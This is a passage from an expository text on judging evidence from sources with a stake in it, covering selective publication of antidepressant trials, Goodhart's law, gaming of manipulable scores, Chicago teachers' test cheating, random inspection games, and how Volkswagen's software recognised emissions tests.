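The judge convicts as long as this is at least 0.5, so x can be as high as 3/7. Of 100 defendants, all 30 guilty ones get the incriminating result, and so do 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge sees 60 incriminating results, knows that half of them are wrong, and convicts all 60 defendants. The result has a likelihood ratio of 7/3, just enough to turn 3 to 7 odds of guilt into even odds.

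A real prosecutor could come close to this by ordering a blood-group test instead of a DNA test. If the blood at the scene belongs to a group that 43% of people share, a guilty defendant always matches, and so do about three in seven innocent ones. Nobody has lied or hidden anything, and the judge has reasoned correctly.

The judge gains nothing from this investigation. If she acquitted everyone without one, she would be right about 70 defendants in 100. With it, she correctly convicts 30 and correctly acquits 40, which is again 70. Only the prosecutor benefits, because he has put just enough information into the result to change her decision.

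The result that clears a defendant is completely reliable, since no guilty person ever gets it. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove more generally that, under the test that is best for the source, a reader who takes the action the source likes least is certain that it is the right one. A reader can therefore trust an unfavourable result from a test that the source designed much more than a favourable one.

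A higher standard of proof would force the prosecutor to investigate better. If the judge convicted only when she was at least 90% sure of guilt, the prosecutor could let no more than about 3 of the 70 innocent defendants receive the incriminating result, and the judge would be right about 97 people in 100. But she would have to stick to that standard even when she thought a defendant was 60% likely to be guilty and, by her own values, would rather convict him.

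The prosecutor also needs to know how likely the judge thinks guilt is before seeing the evidence. In *Data-Driven Persuasion (2025)*, an inexperienced prosecutor doesn't know how common guilt is, although the judge does. If he designs the investigation assuming that 30% of defendants are guilty, but the true figure is 25%, an incriminating result raises the probability of guilt to only 44%, and the judge convicts nobody. A source unsure what will satisfy the reader has to leave a margin by choosing a more informative test, but readers remove that uncertainty if they publish the exact score they require.

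Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the prosecutor cannot conceal a result. If he could order several investigations and report only the incriminating ones, he would have the advantages of both designing the investigations and selecting the results. For decades, companies testing antidepressants could design their own trials, and doctors who relied on medical journals had no good way to tell how many trials went unpublished.

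### The antidepressant trials that doctors didn't see

In 1979 the psychologist Robert Rosenthal coined the term "file drawer problem" for researchers' habit of publishing positive results much more readily than negative ones. *Prying Open the File Drawer* (Sparks, 2009) describes Rosenthal's worst case. When a treatment has no effect, about 5% of studies will still seem to find one by chance, by the usual statistical standard. If journals published only those studies and the other 95% stayed in drawers, the whole published literature would support a treatment that does nothing.

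Rosenthal later joined a team that could examine some unpublished studies. A company that wants to sell a drug in the United States must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) the trials that will support its application. It must state in advance which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the data. It must then report the results by those methods and submit the raw data, which the FDA's statisticians reanalyse. The company therefore cannot drop a disappointing trial from the FDA's files or change its main outcome.

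For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients. They then searched for a journal article on each trial and wrote to the drug company when they couldn't find one. Most of the trials labelled "questionable" in the table below missed their main outcome but succeeded on several lesser ones.

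| FDA's verdict on the trial | Trials | Published in line with the verdict | Published as positive despite the verdict | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

Someone who read every article would have found 51 trials, 48 of which (94%) appeared successful. The FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive. A favourable article was still some evidence that its trial had gone well, because the FDA also considered 37 of those 48 trials positive.

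Some trials were left out entirely, and others were reported selectively. In the 11 trials that were published as successes, contrary to the FDA's judgment, the drug had not done significantly better than a placebo on the main outcome chosen in advance. Each article presented another, positive result as if it had been the main one. Nine articles omitted the original outcome, and two gave it less prominence.

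The team measured each drug's benefit as an effect size, the difference between the drug and placebo groups divided by the typical spread between patients. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. The average effect size was 0.31 for all the trials in the FDA's files, 0.37 for the published trials using the FDA's figures, and 0.41 for those same trials using the journal articles' figures. Leaving out trials therefore accounts for roughly 0.06 of the exaggeration, and the way the articles reported the rest accounts for about 0.04.

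When Turner and colleagues combined the trials for each of the 12 drugs, every drug beat placebo, but by less than the journal articles suggested. The team could not determine whether companies had failed to submit the missing studies or editors had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials together, so they probably counted a few trials as unpublished that had appeared in some form. Neither limitation makes the published average much more reliable, because a doctor who relies on it will overestimate the drugs whether companies or editors did the selecting.

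Doctors couldn't easily have spotted the gap from the articles themselves. One common check looks for suspiciously strong results in small trials, on the theory that small failed trials are the easiest to leave unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that visual inspection of the published data showed no such pattern. This is to be expected, because the missing trials were about as large as the published ones, with a median of 146 patients compared with 153. Counting the missing trials wouldn't have been enough either. All of the fluoxetine (Prozac) trials had been published, yet the FDA's figures still gave an effect about a tenth smaller than the published figures did.

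A trial's absence from the journals would have been excellent evidence of a disappointing result if doctors had known the trial existed. The FDA had judged 22 of the 23 unpublished trials negative or questionable, so a doctor with the full list could have assumed that every missing trial had disappointed and been wrong only once. But a doctor who saw only the journals was in the position of Dye's investors, unable to tell a company that was hiding a trial from one that had never run it.

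### Registering a study before the results exist

A public register makes that kind of silence visible. If a company has to list each trial and its main outcome before the trial starts, readers can later see which trials never produced an article and which articles changed the main outcome. The company must also commit before it knows which trials and outcomes will look good. It can no longer choose among results, though it can still choose a weak comparison or a convenient dose, as the prosecutor chose his investigation.

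The United States opened a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov, in 2000, but few researchers used it at first. In 2004 an international committee of medical journal editors announced that its members would publish only trials registered in advance, and the following year registrations rose by 73% in five months. A 2007 American law made registration compulsory for many trials and required a public database of basic results.

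*Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (Turner, Cipriani and colleagues, 2022) repeated the comparison for four antidepressants that the FDA had approved between 2008 and 2013. The drugs had been tested in 30 trials with 13,747 patients, and the FDA again judged half of the trials positive. Companies published all 15 positive trials as positive. Of the other 15, they published seven with the disappointing results stated plainly, left six unpublished, and reported two only in a joint article that highlighted a positive result. The share of unsuccessful trials that companies reported openly had risen from 11% for the older drugs to 47% for these four.

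The joint article shows how much freedom a determined author still has in reporting results. Neither of its two trials had succeeded, and combining them by the planned method would not have produced a significant result either. The authors got a significant combined result by changing how they handled patients who dropped out. They put this result in the abstract and did not report the two separate failures until the fifth page of the results.

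For the newer drugs, the average effect was 0.24 in the FDA's files and 0.29 in the journals, so the exaggeration had halved from 0.10 to 0.05. It disappeared when the team counted only doses that the FDA had unambiguously approved, for which both sources gave 0.33. That doesn't fully show that the journals were reliable, because the FDA approves the doses that succeed, and companies publish successful results anyway. The problem was concentrated in two of the drugs. For vilazodone, five of seven trials never appeared in the journals, and the effect was 0.28 there against 0.16 in the FDA's files. For the two newest drugs, every trial appeared with its true outcome.

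The team's list of trials also gives some direct evidence about registration. It has a public registry number for 22 of the 30 trials, and all 22 appeared in print in some form. Of the eight without a number, six never appeared. Among the unsuccessful trials, companies openly reported six of the eight with a number and one of the seven without. The groups are small, and these figures don't prove that registering a trial made its company publish it. Many of the trials without a number tested the same drug, and a company that planned to publish a trial had a reason to register it because journals had begun to require it.

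Turner and colleagues think it reasonable to credit the new rules with much of the improvement, but add that lawsuits and bad publicity over antidepressants might have caused it anyway. Another group found a similar improvement in trials of heart disease and diabetes drugs, which were registered more often and published less selectively after the 2007 law than before it.

Compliance has been much weaker than the rules suggest. By the time of the 2022 paper, the government had not collected the more than $5 billion in fines that had built up under the 2007 law. Many journals that officially support advance registration still published a substantial number of trials that were registered late or not at all. A study of depression treatments found that proper registration and reporting had improved but were still very rare years after they became mandatory. A registry entry made after the results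 came in is another selected record, so before relying on an entry, a reader should check that it is dated before the trial began and compare its outcome with the one in the article.

Under a scheme called Registered Reports, a journal reviews a study's question and methods and makes a preliminary decision on whether to publish before the researchers run the study. This prevents editors' preference for exciting results from affecting that decision, which a register alone cannot do. More than 300 journals had adopted or offered the scheme by late 2021, although few major medical journals had.

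### Working through a selected file

Suppose a publisher wants to sell a school a reading programme and sends it six evaluations, all genuine and all favourable. An evaluation is favourable 80% of the time if the programme works and 20% of the time if it doesn't, so each favourable evaluation has a likelihood ratio of 4 and each unfavourable one has a ratio of one quarter.

The school should first ask how many evaluations the publisher ran, because that number affects the result most. Six successes out of six have a combined ratio of 4,096. With three failures as well, the ratio is 64, and with six it is 1, which means the file provides no evidence. The school should try to get the number from someone other than the publisher, such as a register, a funder or the schools that took part. If nobody has a list, it can estimate how many evaluations the publisher could have afforded.

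Next, the school should ask when the publisher chose these six evaluations. If the publisher ran twelve but announced beforehand which six would count, the ratio of 4,096 still stands, because the results couldn't have influenced the choice. The school should then compare each report with its original plan, since an evaluation designed to measure comprehension may have reported reading speed instead.

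Particular gaps are worth interpreting only after that. If the file contains nothing about dyslexic pupils, the school should find out whether the evaluators recorded which pupils were dyslexic. If they did, the publisher could easily have produced the figures, and the school should suspect that the results were poor. If nobody recorded it, the gap gives little reason to expect either a good or a bad result.

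The school also needs to know who designed the tests, because the 20% pass rate for a useless programme was an assumption. If the publisher built the tests around the programme's own word lists, pupils might do well on them without reading any better, and a useless programme might pass 60% of the time. Six successes out of six would then have a ratio of only about 5.6, even if the publisher had hidden nothing.

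## Checking whether a measure has been spoiled by its use

If a publisher builds a test around his own reading programme, the test is biased in the programme's favour from the start. Other measures work well for years and become misleading only when people begin to act on them.

### Two laws from the 1970s

Around 1970, economists at the Bank of England were using equations to estimate how much money people and firms in Britain would want to hold. One of them, L. D. Price, concluded that the equations explained the past well enough to be a useful guide for policy. Hacche recalls this conclusion in *The demand for money in the United Kingdom*, which re-examined the equations in the light of later experience. In 1971 Britain adopted a new approach to monetary management. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, calls the attempt to operate it "troublesome and at times unhappy".

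Other countries had similar trouble. Central banks wanted to control inflation by controlling the supply of money, which could be measured in several ways. Each bank tended to target the measure that had kept the steadiest relationship with national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen. At a conference in Sydney that year, Charles Goodhart remarked that a statistical relationship tends to break down when policymakers use it to control something. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), a first-person account reposted on a blog about central banking, he says he meant this as a humorous, throwaway line and based it on limited observation. In the best-known version, from 1997, Marilyn Strathern says that a measure stops being a good one once people make it their target.

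Some decline was likely anyway. The oil shock of 1973 disturbed every economy, and when a bank picks the steadiest of several relationships, its steadiness is probably due partly to luck. But the oil shock affected the other measures of money too, and the end of that luck should only bring the chosen measure back into line with them. *On Some Recent Developments in Monetary Economics*, a Reserve Bank of Australia paper, cites a 1985 study by Andersen of several developed countries. In each country, the targeted measure had a different relationship with the economy from the untargeted ones.

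The American psychologist Donald Campbell reached a similar law by studying how governments evaluate social programmes. He held that the more people use a quantitative indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will distort the activity it is supposed to monitor. He admitted his evidence was mostly anecdotal. Some American police forces, for example, were under pressure to raise the share of crimes they solved. A burglar caught in the act could get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries. The sociologist Jerome Skolnick believed that many burglars confessed to crimes they hadn't committed, so that police recorded too many crimes as solved and burglars got sentences that were too light.

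Campbell also compared Chicago's vote count with its census. People trusted the census more, even though it had very few precautions protecting it and the vote count had elaborate ones. He thought they were right, because votes had always decided who got jobs and money, while politicians had made little use of the census.

### Four ways a measure can fail

In 2018, David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant distinguished four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law. *Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates one of them with a coach who chooses basketball players by height alone, and the example can be extended to the others.

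| Mechanism | What goes wrong | In basketball | Needs a strategic source? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regressional | The measure and the goal are imperfectly correlated, so the highest scorers are less exceptional than their scores | The tallest applicant is probably not the best player | No |
| Extremal | Selection reaches a range where the old relationship no longer holds | The tallest person in the world may have an illness that makes running difficult | No |
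| Causal | Someone changes the measure in a way that doesn't affect the goal | A coach issues thicker soles to the whole team | No |
| Adversarial | Sources exploit the reader's reliance on the measure | Applicants put lifts in their shoes | Yes |

A reader can correct for the regressional mechanism with Bayes' rule, by inferring a somewhat lower quality than a high score suggests. *Embedded Agency* considers the extremal mechanism harder to anticipate, because the change can be sharp and come with little warning. *The Problem with Metrics is a Fundamental Problem for AI* (2020) describes the causal mechanism as intervening on a measure whose link with the goal isn't causal.

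A score can stop predicting quality even if nobody cheated. Goodhart's case may have involved little deception, since borrowers and banks could respond to a new policy without caring what the Bank of England inferred from their behaviour. But he adds that authorities with a target often want to show that they have met it. They may then overlook manipulation by others, because they also benefit from a good score.

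### Muddled information

Gaming would do little harm if everybody gamed equally. If every school inflated its marks by seven points, a reader could subtract seven. *Muddled Information* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) considers sources that differ both in their natural level, which is what they would score if nothing depended on the score, and in their gaming ability, which is how easily they can raise the score above that level. As the stakes rise, the score reveals more about gaming ability and less about natural levels. In Spence's model, by contrast, the workers who found schooling easier were the ones employers wanted.

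A simple case shows how much the reader loses. Let n be a source's natural level, g its gaming ability and w the weight that the reader gives the score. Sources game more when the score counts for more, so:

score = n + wg

Suppose n and g are independent, and each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The reader estimates n by multiplying the score by w. The estimate is then wn + w²g, which misses n by (1 − w)n in one direction and w²g in the other. Since n and g are independent, the average squared error is:

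(1 − w)² + w⁴

Before anyone games the score, it equals n, so a reader who knows only the old data will give it a weight of 1. The sources respond by gaming it, and the error becomes 1. A weight of 0, which ignores the score, also gives an error of 1, so a reader who takes gamed scores at face value does no better than one who ignores them.

She can collect new data and correct the weight. When sources are responding to a weight of w, the weight that best fits their scores is the covariance of n with the score divided by the variance of the score, or 1/(1 + w²). After a weight of 1, the best weight is 0.5. But the sources then game less, which makes 0.8 the best weight, and that makes them game more. The corrections continue through 0.61 and 0.73 and settle where the weight no longer changes:

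w = 1/(1 + w²), or w³ + w = 1

This gives a weight of about 0.68. The error is 0.32² + 0.68⁴, which comes to 0.32.

She could instead choose a weight beforehand and keep to it, taking into account how the sources will respond. The smallest error is where the slope of (1 − w)² + w⁴ is zero:

4w³ = 2(1 − w), or 2w³ + w = 1

The solution is about 0.59, and the error falls to 0.29.

| Weight on the score | Share of the variation in scores that comes from natural levels | Average squared error |
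|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 0.3 | 92% | 0.50 |
| 0.59 | 74% | 0.29 |
| 0.68 | 68% | 0.32 |
| 0.8 | 61% | 0.45 |
| 1 | 50% | 1.00 |

This example comes from Frankel and Kartik's *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (2019), which proves that in their linear model the best weight to commit to is always lower than the weight a reader reaches by repeated correction. At 0.68 the reader is already making the best use of the scores she has, so a slightly lower weight barely reduces her accuracy. The lower weight also reduces gaming, which improves the scores enough to outweigh that loss.

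It is hard for the reader to keep to the lower weight. Once sources have responded to 0.59, the weight that best fits their scores is 0.74, and switching to it would cut the error to 0.26. But if sources expect her to switch, they'll game their scores more, and she ends up back at 0.68. A reader with competitors may not be able to resist switching. Frankel and Kartik expect a college that competes with many others for students to use test scores as fully as it can, even though admissions would be more accurate if all colleges relied on them less.

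Higher stakes make scores less informative. If the prize doubles and each source pushes its score twice as far for any given weight, repeated correction settles at a weight of 0.5 with an error of 0.5. Half of the variation in scores then comes from gaming ability. Committing to a weight of 0.42 reduces the error only to 0.46. Stakes can also rise without the original reader doing anything. *Muddled Information* shows that letting more people see the scores can leave existing readers with worse information. For example, if employers and landlords begin to check credit scores, borrowers have more reason to game them, and banks may learn less about who repays.

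The exact weights matter less than the direction of the correction, and even the direction depends on what the reader wants. A student who is good at preparing for exams may also do well at university, and a college that values this ability enough should give the exam more weight than repeated correction would. A reader with several measures should shift weight towards those that are harder to game. Frankel and Kartik suggest that if the length of a borrower's credit history is harder to manipulate than how much of her credit she is using, credit scores should give more weight to the first and less to the second than would best fit the current data.

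### Learning more by seeing less

A reader who can't trust herself to underuse a score may be able to arrange to see only part of it. In *Bayesian Elicitation*, Whitmeyer (2020) gives the example of a company executive who must decide whether to close a local branch. She wants to keep it open only if it is viable, as two thirds of branches are, but only the branch manager knows whether it is. He also decides whether to buy new equipment. Making the right choice for his branch is worth 1 to him, and keeping the branch open is worth 2 whether or not it is viable.

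If the executive can see the investment, she learns nothing from it. Suppose she closed every branch that didn't invest. The manager of a failing branch would then buy the equipment, giving up 1 to gain 2. All branches would look the same, so she would keep them all open and be right two thirds of the time.

Now suppose the executive sees only a report from a neutral middle manager, and closes a branch only if the report is "bad". The middle manager always reports "fine" if the branch invests. If it doesn't, he reports "fine" half the time and "bad" the other half. The manager of a failing branch now gets 2 if he invests, because the branch stays open. If he doesn't invest, he gets 1 for the right decision and an even chance of another 2, which also averages 2. He no longer gains by pretending, so he can make the honest choice, and a slightly lower chance of "bad" would make him strictly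 prefer it. Out of six branches, the executive correctly keeps four open, correctly closes one and wrongly keeps one open, so she is right five sixths of the time.

The executive does better because the blurred report makes the branch manager willing to choose honestly, and his honest choices contain more information than the blurring removes. Hiding the investment completely would also make managers honest, but she couldn't benefit from their honesty. Whitmeyer proves that when the reader has only two actions and cares about the source's choice only as evidence, a well-designed blur does as well as a binding promise about how she will use that evidence. The middle manager must be neutral, though, and the executive must be unable to check the accounts herself, because the branch manager will buy the equipment if he suspects that she'll look.

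### Teachers who changed the answers

In *Rotten Apples* (2003), the economists Brian Jacob and Steven Levitt looked for cheating by teachers and school administrators in Chicago. Every May, pupils there took a multiple-choice test with one section on reading and three on mathematics. The researchers had every pupil's answer to every question from 1993 to 2000. They could not tell whether a teacher had altered answer sheets, given pupils the answers or taught from a leaked copy, but all three should leave similar traces.

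One sign was a large rise in a class's scores followed by a small rise or a fall the next year. Real learning should mostly last, while marks that a teacher has added disappear when the pupils take the next test honestly. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain from 0 to 1 among all classes and calculated:

(this year's rank)² + (1 − next year's rank)²

A class that ranks at 0.95 one year and 0.10 the next scores 1.71 out of a possible 2. A talented teacher's class that also ranks at 0.95, but whose pupils make average progress the year after, scores 1.15.

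The other sign was an unusual pattern of answers. The quickest way to cheat is to fill in the same run of correct answers for many pupils, so the researchers searched each class for the block of identical answers least likely to occur by chance. They also measured how closely pupils' answers agreed across the whole test, and whether the agreement was concentrated in a few questions. Finally, they checked whether pupils missed more easy questions and got more hard ones right than others with the same total score.

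An honest class can show either sign, perhaps because it had a lucky year or because its teacher spent months on fractions. But in honest classes the two signs should be mostly unrelated. Among the three quarters of classes with the least suspicious answers, big swings in scores became only slightly more common as the answers grew stranger. Among those with the most suspicious answers, big swings became much more common. Jacob and Levitt extended the gentle trend to the most suspicious classes and counted the excess of classes with big swings above it as cheating. This let them estimate how common cheating was without deciding whether any particular teacher had cheated.

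The researchers estimated that between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes cheated on at least one section each year, depending on where they set the cut-offs. The true rate was probably higher, because their method missed much of the cheating they simulated by altering real answer sheets. When they changed three answers for a quarter of a class, it detected only 4% of the classes. When they changed six answers for half of a class, it detected a little over half of the classes. It flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which honest teaching had raised scores by the same six questions for half the pupils. A flag was therefore more than 25 times as likely for that kind of cheating as for that kind of good teaching. When the researchers shuffled pupils into imaginary classes, they found no cheating.

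Teachers also cheated more when the incentives were stronger. From 1996 the city put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of pupils reached the national norm in reading, and began to hold back pupils in certain grades who failed minimum standards. By the strictest definition, teachers cheated on 1.1% of individual tests. In classes whose earlier scores were well below average, one of the new policies raised the cheating rate by about 0.4 percentage points and the other by about 0.65. The rate did not change significantly in classes well above average, which neither policy was likely to affect. Teachers who gave the test to their own pupils were about 50% more likely to cheat. Cheating was 65% less common in classes with pupils from two grades, where a teacher would have had to work with two different sets of answers.

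The best evidence for the method came in 2002, when the city let Jacob and Levitt choose more than 100 classes to retest a few weeks after the original test, under conditions that made cheating impossible. The table shows how much each group's average score had risen since the previous spring on the original test and on the retest.

| Classes | Reading, original | Reading, retest | Maths, original | Maths, retest |
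|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely to have cheated | 28.8 | 12.6 | 30.0 | 19.3 |
| Suspicious answers but no large gain | 16.6 | 7.8 | 17.3 | 6.8 |
| Large gain but no suspicious answers | 20.6 | 21.1 | 28.8 | 25.5 |
| Chosen at random (subjects combined) | 14.5 | 12.2 | 14.5 | 12.2 |

The second row suggests that some weak teachers had cheated just enough to look average. High scores usually fall a little on a retest, because some pupils were lucky the first time, but the classes in the third row, whose answers looked honest, kept nearly all of their gains. Luck therefore can't explain why the suspected cheats in the first row lost 16 points in reading. The city used the results to begin disciplinary action against some staff. The retest shows that the method could pick out likely cheats, but it doesn't confirm that about one class in twenty cheated, since that figure depends on extending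 the trend line.

### Four checks and their innocent explanations

Few readers have hundreds of thousands of answer sheets, but the same reasoning works with less data. Suppose a city starts paying its schools a bonus for each pupil who scores at least 60 out of 100 in a maths test. Three years later, the average mark has risen by nine points, and the mayor wants to know how much of the rise is real.

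She should first compare the test with an unrewarded measure of the same thing, to see whether there is any inflation to explain. Suppose similar pupils also sit a national survey test that earns nobody a bonus, and their average on it has risen by only two points. The two tests may cover different topics, so she should repeat the comparison using only questions on topics that both cover. Pupils may also make less effort on the survey, but if their effort on it was always low, that can't explain why the two averages have moved apart since the bonus began. If no unrewarded test exists, the city can retest a sample of pupils, as Chicago did.

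Then she should look at the marks around 60. In the year before the bonus, 410 pupils scored 58 or 59, and 400 scored 60 or 61. Now the figures are 150 and 660. Better teaching would raise some pupils from 59 to 64 and others from 54 to 59, so it wouldn't leave a gap just below the pass mark and a pile just above it. But markers who honestly re-read near misses could produce that pattern. An outside examiner can re-mark scripts from both sides of the line to see whether the added marks were deserved. The city could also move the pass mark to 65, since a pile caused by the bonus should move with it.

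*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (2020) lists New York's high school exit exams and pollution monitoring in China among documented cases of manipulation. Pollution readings just below a legal limit are similarly suspect. In Chicago, teachers cheated most for pupils between the 25th and 50th percentiles of national ability, whose scores were closest to the norm used to decide probation.

A year later, the mayor can check whether the gains lasted. Suppose pupils who had gained 15 points under the bonus scheme kept only 4 of them when they sat a college entrance test. Some of the loss comes from forgetting and some from good luck that didn't repeat, so she needs to compare them with pupils who made similar gains at schools outside the scheme. If those pupils kept 11 points, forgetting and luck account for about 4 of the 11 points that pupils in the scheme lost. This check misses inflation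 that is renewed each year, because a pupil whose next teacher also cheats appears to keep his gains.

Finally, she should check when the rise began. If it started two years before the bonus, it needs another explanation. If it started with the bonus, it might still be due to a new textbook or a different intake of pupils, so she should compare schools that had much to gain from the bonus with schools where nearly everyone already passed. But the city introduced the bonus to make schools teach better, and honest improvement would also start with the bonus and be greatest in the schools with the most to gain. These checks can link the rise to the bonus, but she needs the unrewarded test to tell whether the pupils learned more maths.

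### When a gamed measure is worth keeping

If the checks show that the marks are inflated, the mayor can no longer use the average mark to measure progress, but she may still be able to use the marks to decide which schools need help. In the linear example, a reader who took the scores at face value had an error as large as if she had ignored them. But if both traits follow a bell curve, ranking sources by those scores still puts 75% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for a coin toss. At a weight of 0.59, it would put 83% in the right order.

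The ranking is most reliable when the better sources are also at least as good at gaming the measure. Frankel and Kartik expect this for school tests, because pupils from richer families tend to have both better preparation and better coaching. They expect the opposite for online reviews, since a seller who pays for fake reviews may also skimp on the product. If the worst sellers game the most, the measure can rank them above better ones.

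A ranking may also be reliable in the middle and unreliable at the top. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that the damage depends on how often the measure and the goal differ by an extreme amount. When very large discrepancies are fairly common, pushing the measure higher can harm the goal. The mayor could then use the marks to find the weakest third of schools but not give a prize to the highest scorer.

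The false confessions by Campbell's burglars are a reason to drop some measures even if they still rank sources correctly. The police force with the highest share of crimes recorded as solved may really be the best, but that is a poor reason to keep rewarding false confessions. A school test that leads teachers to neglect untested subjects does similar harm, and the mayor has to weigh that harm against whatever pupils gain from the bonus.

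Much of the gaming may also be easy to prevent. Jacob and Levitt thought that ordinary safeguards, like those used for American college entrance exams, could greatly reduce the cheating they had found. After each test in Chicago, school staff "cleaned" the answer sheets by erasing stray marks and darkening faint ones before sending them to the central office. The city could have kept the test and given the cleaning to someone whose school wasn't at risk of probation.

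## Using inspections and records the source cannot prepare

Cheating was easier for the Chicago teachers because they knew when the test would take place, what it would measure and who would handle the answer sheets afterwards. A reader can remove these advantages by inspecting at times the source cannot predict, examining its evidence in unexpected ways, or using records that somebody else keeps.

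### Random inspections

Suppose a factory saves £1,000 on any day that it dumps its waste untreated, and ends up £9,000 worse off if an inspector catches it. If the inspector visits with probability p each day, dumping earns the factory on average, in thousands of pounds:

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

Dumping breaks even when the chance of a visit is 10%, and above that it loses money on average. For a gain G and a loss L, the chance of a visit has to exceed G/(G + L) to make dumping unprofitable. With a gain of £1,000, a chance just above 1% would be enough if the factory stood to lose £99,000, but the inspector would have to come on more than half of all days if it stood to lose only £1,000.

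Game theorists call this an inspection game. They began studying such games in the 1960s to analyse arms control (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, *Inspection games*, 2002), and later applied them to auditing and pollution.

A factory that dumps every day for 20 days, with a 10% risk of being caught each day, has a 0.9²⁰, or 12%, chance of escaping detection. A factory that never dumps will always have a clean record if the inspector makes no mistakes. A clean 20-day record is therefore about eight times as likely from a factory that never dumps as from one that dumps daily. But a factory that dumped only once in those 20 days would still have a 90% chance of a clean record, so the record hardly distinguishes it from one that never dumped. Because random inspections are much better at detecting repeated violations than single ones, the city needs another safeguard if a single act of dumping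 could poison a river.

If an inspector comes every tenth day, the factory can dump on the other nine, gain £9,000 and keep a clean record. A random schedule with the same average number of visits avoids this, even if the inspector announces the method. He can tell every factory that he rolls a ten-sided die each morning and visits on a one, because they still can't predict whether he will come that day.

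The announcement can even help the inspector. Suppose each visit costs the city £100, and a day's dumping does £2,000 of damage unless a visit prevents it. If every factory complies, visits waste money and the inspector is tempted to stop making them, but then the factories start dumping again. Neither side gains by changing its behaviour when he visits on 10% of days and factories dump on 5%. Staying in then costs the city an average of 0.05 × £2,000, or £100, the same as a visit, so the city loses £100 a day for each factory either way. If he instead announces that he will visit on 11% of days and keeps to it, which Avenhaus and colleagues call leadership, the factories have no reason to dump and the city spends only £11 a day on each.

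The inspector must keep visiting even after months of finding nothing, which is hard to do. The reader who did better by giving test scores less weight than the data justified had a similar problem, because she was always tempted to reverse her decision. An inspector can commit himself to the visits by rolling the die in front of a witness or by publishing how many visits he made.

A fixed number of inspections causes a different problem. Von Stengel (2014) studies a generalisation of a game by Dresher, in which an inspector must spread a few inspections over more periods. Suppose the inspector can make one visit in two days, and the factory will dump at most once. If p is the chance he visits on the first day, the factory earns 1 − 10p on average by dumping that day, as before. It earns p on average by waiting, because it can dump safely on the second day if he has already visited, and will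 comply if he hasn't. He limits the factory's gain most when the two are equal, at p = 1/11. He should save his visit for the second day ten times out of eleven, and the factory still gains £91 on average.

Von Stengel notes that an inspector who commits to his strategy can induce legal behaviour "as long as inspections remain". Once they run out, nothing deters the source. Deciding at random each day whether to visit avoids this problem, because a visit on Monday doesn't change the chance of one on Tuesday. It also makes the workload uneven. An inspector with a 10% chance of visiting each day expects two visits in 20 days, but about 4% of the time he will have to make five or more.

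### How Volkswagen's cars recognised a test

Surprise doesn't help if the source can recognise an inspection once it begins and still has time to respond. American regulators tested new cars on a dynamometer, a set of rollers that lets the wheels turn while the car stays in place. The driver followed a published sequence of speeds, the main one of which lasted 31 minutes and covered 11 miles.

In 2006 Volkswagen was developing a diesel engine for the United States, where the limits on nitrogen oxides were about to become much stricter. Supervisors realised that the company could not design one that would both meet the limits and attract enough buyers, according to the statement of facts in Volkswagen's plea agreement with the US Department of Justice. Instead, their engineers designed software to detect the emissions test. When some of them objected, a senior supervisor decided to continue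 and told them, in substance, not to get caught.

Contag, Li and colleagues worked out the mechanism from the cars' software in *How They Did It*. From the moment the engine started, the software treated a test as possible until the car's driving ruled it out. It compared the distance the car had covered with upper and lower limits for each moment of a known test. Once the car had gone outside the limits for every stored test, the software treated it as being on the road and relaxed the emission controls. The software checked five such test profiles at first, and later as many as ten. For some profiles, a later version also checked the steering. If the driver turned the wheel more than 20 degrees from the centre for over a second, the software ruled out a test, because a car being tested on rollers doesn't need to be steered.

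The software leaned towards classifying driving as a test, because missing a real test could expose the scheme, while a false detection only made the car run cleanly for a while. But in 2012 some customers' cars had hardware failures, and engineers suspected that the cars were spending too long in test mode and straining their exhaust systems. They changed the software so that cars started in road mode and switched when they detected a test, and they added the steering check to make detection more reliable. Volkswagen later installed this version in cars already on the road, telling regulators and customers that the update would improve the cars.

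Regulators had seen a simpler version of the trick. From 1991 to 1995, General Motors programmed some Cadillacs to use a richer fuel mixture whenever the air conditioning was on. This fixed a stalling problem but produced too much carbon monoxide, which testers missed because they ran the official test with the air conditioning off. The company paid an $11 million fine and had to recall the cars.

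### The road test

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research organisation, commissioned engineers at West Virginia University to measure what diesel cars emitted in ordinary use. *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (Thompson, Carder and colleagues, 2014) describes the tests. The engineers fitted three cars with portable instruments and drove them on five routes in California, through cities, along motorways and up and down hills. They also drove one of the cars nearly 4,000 kilometres between California and Washington State. The report's summary does not name the models, but WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015) identifies the two worst as Volkswagens.

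| Car | Nitrogen oxides in the official laboratory test | Nitrogen oxides on the five routes |
|---|---|---|
| First Volkswagen | about half the limit | 15 to 35 times the limit |
| Second Volkswagen | just over a third of the limit | 5 to 20 times the limit |
| Another manufacturer's car | not part of the laboratory comparison | at or below the limit, except about 10 times the limit on hills |

The first Volkswagen therefore emitted roughly 30 to 70 times as much on the road as in the laboratory. Some innocent explanations were easy to check. The engineers had scanned all three cars for faults and found none. A cold engine usually emits more, but the laboratory test included a cold start and the road tests began with warm engines, so this difference should have made the road emissions lower. The third car showed that a diesel could meet the limit on most of the same routes when measured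 with the same kind of instruments.

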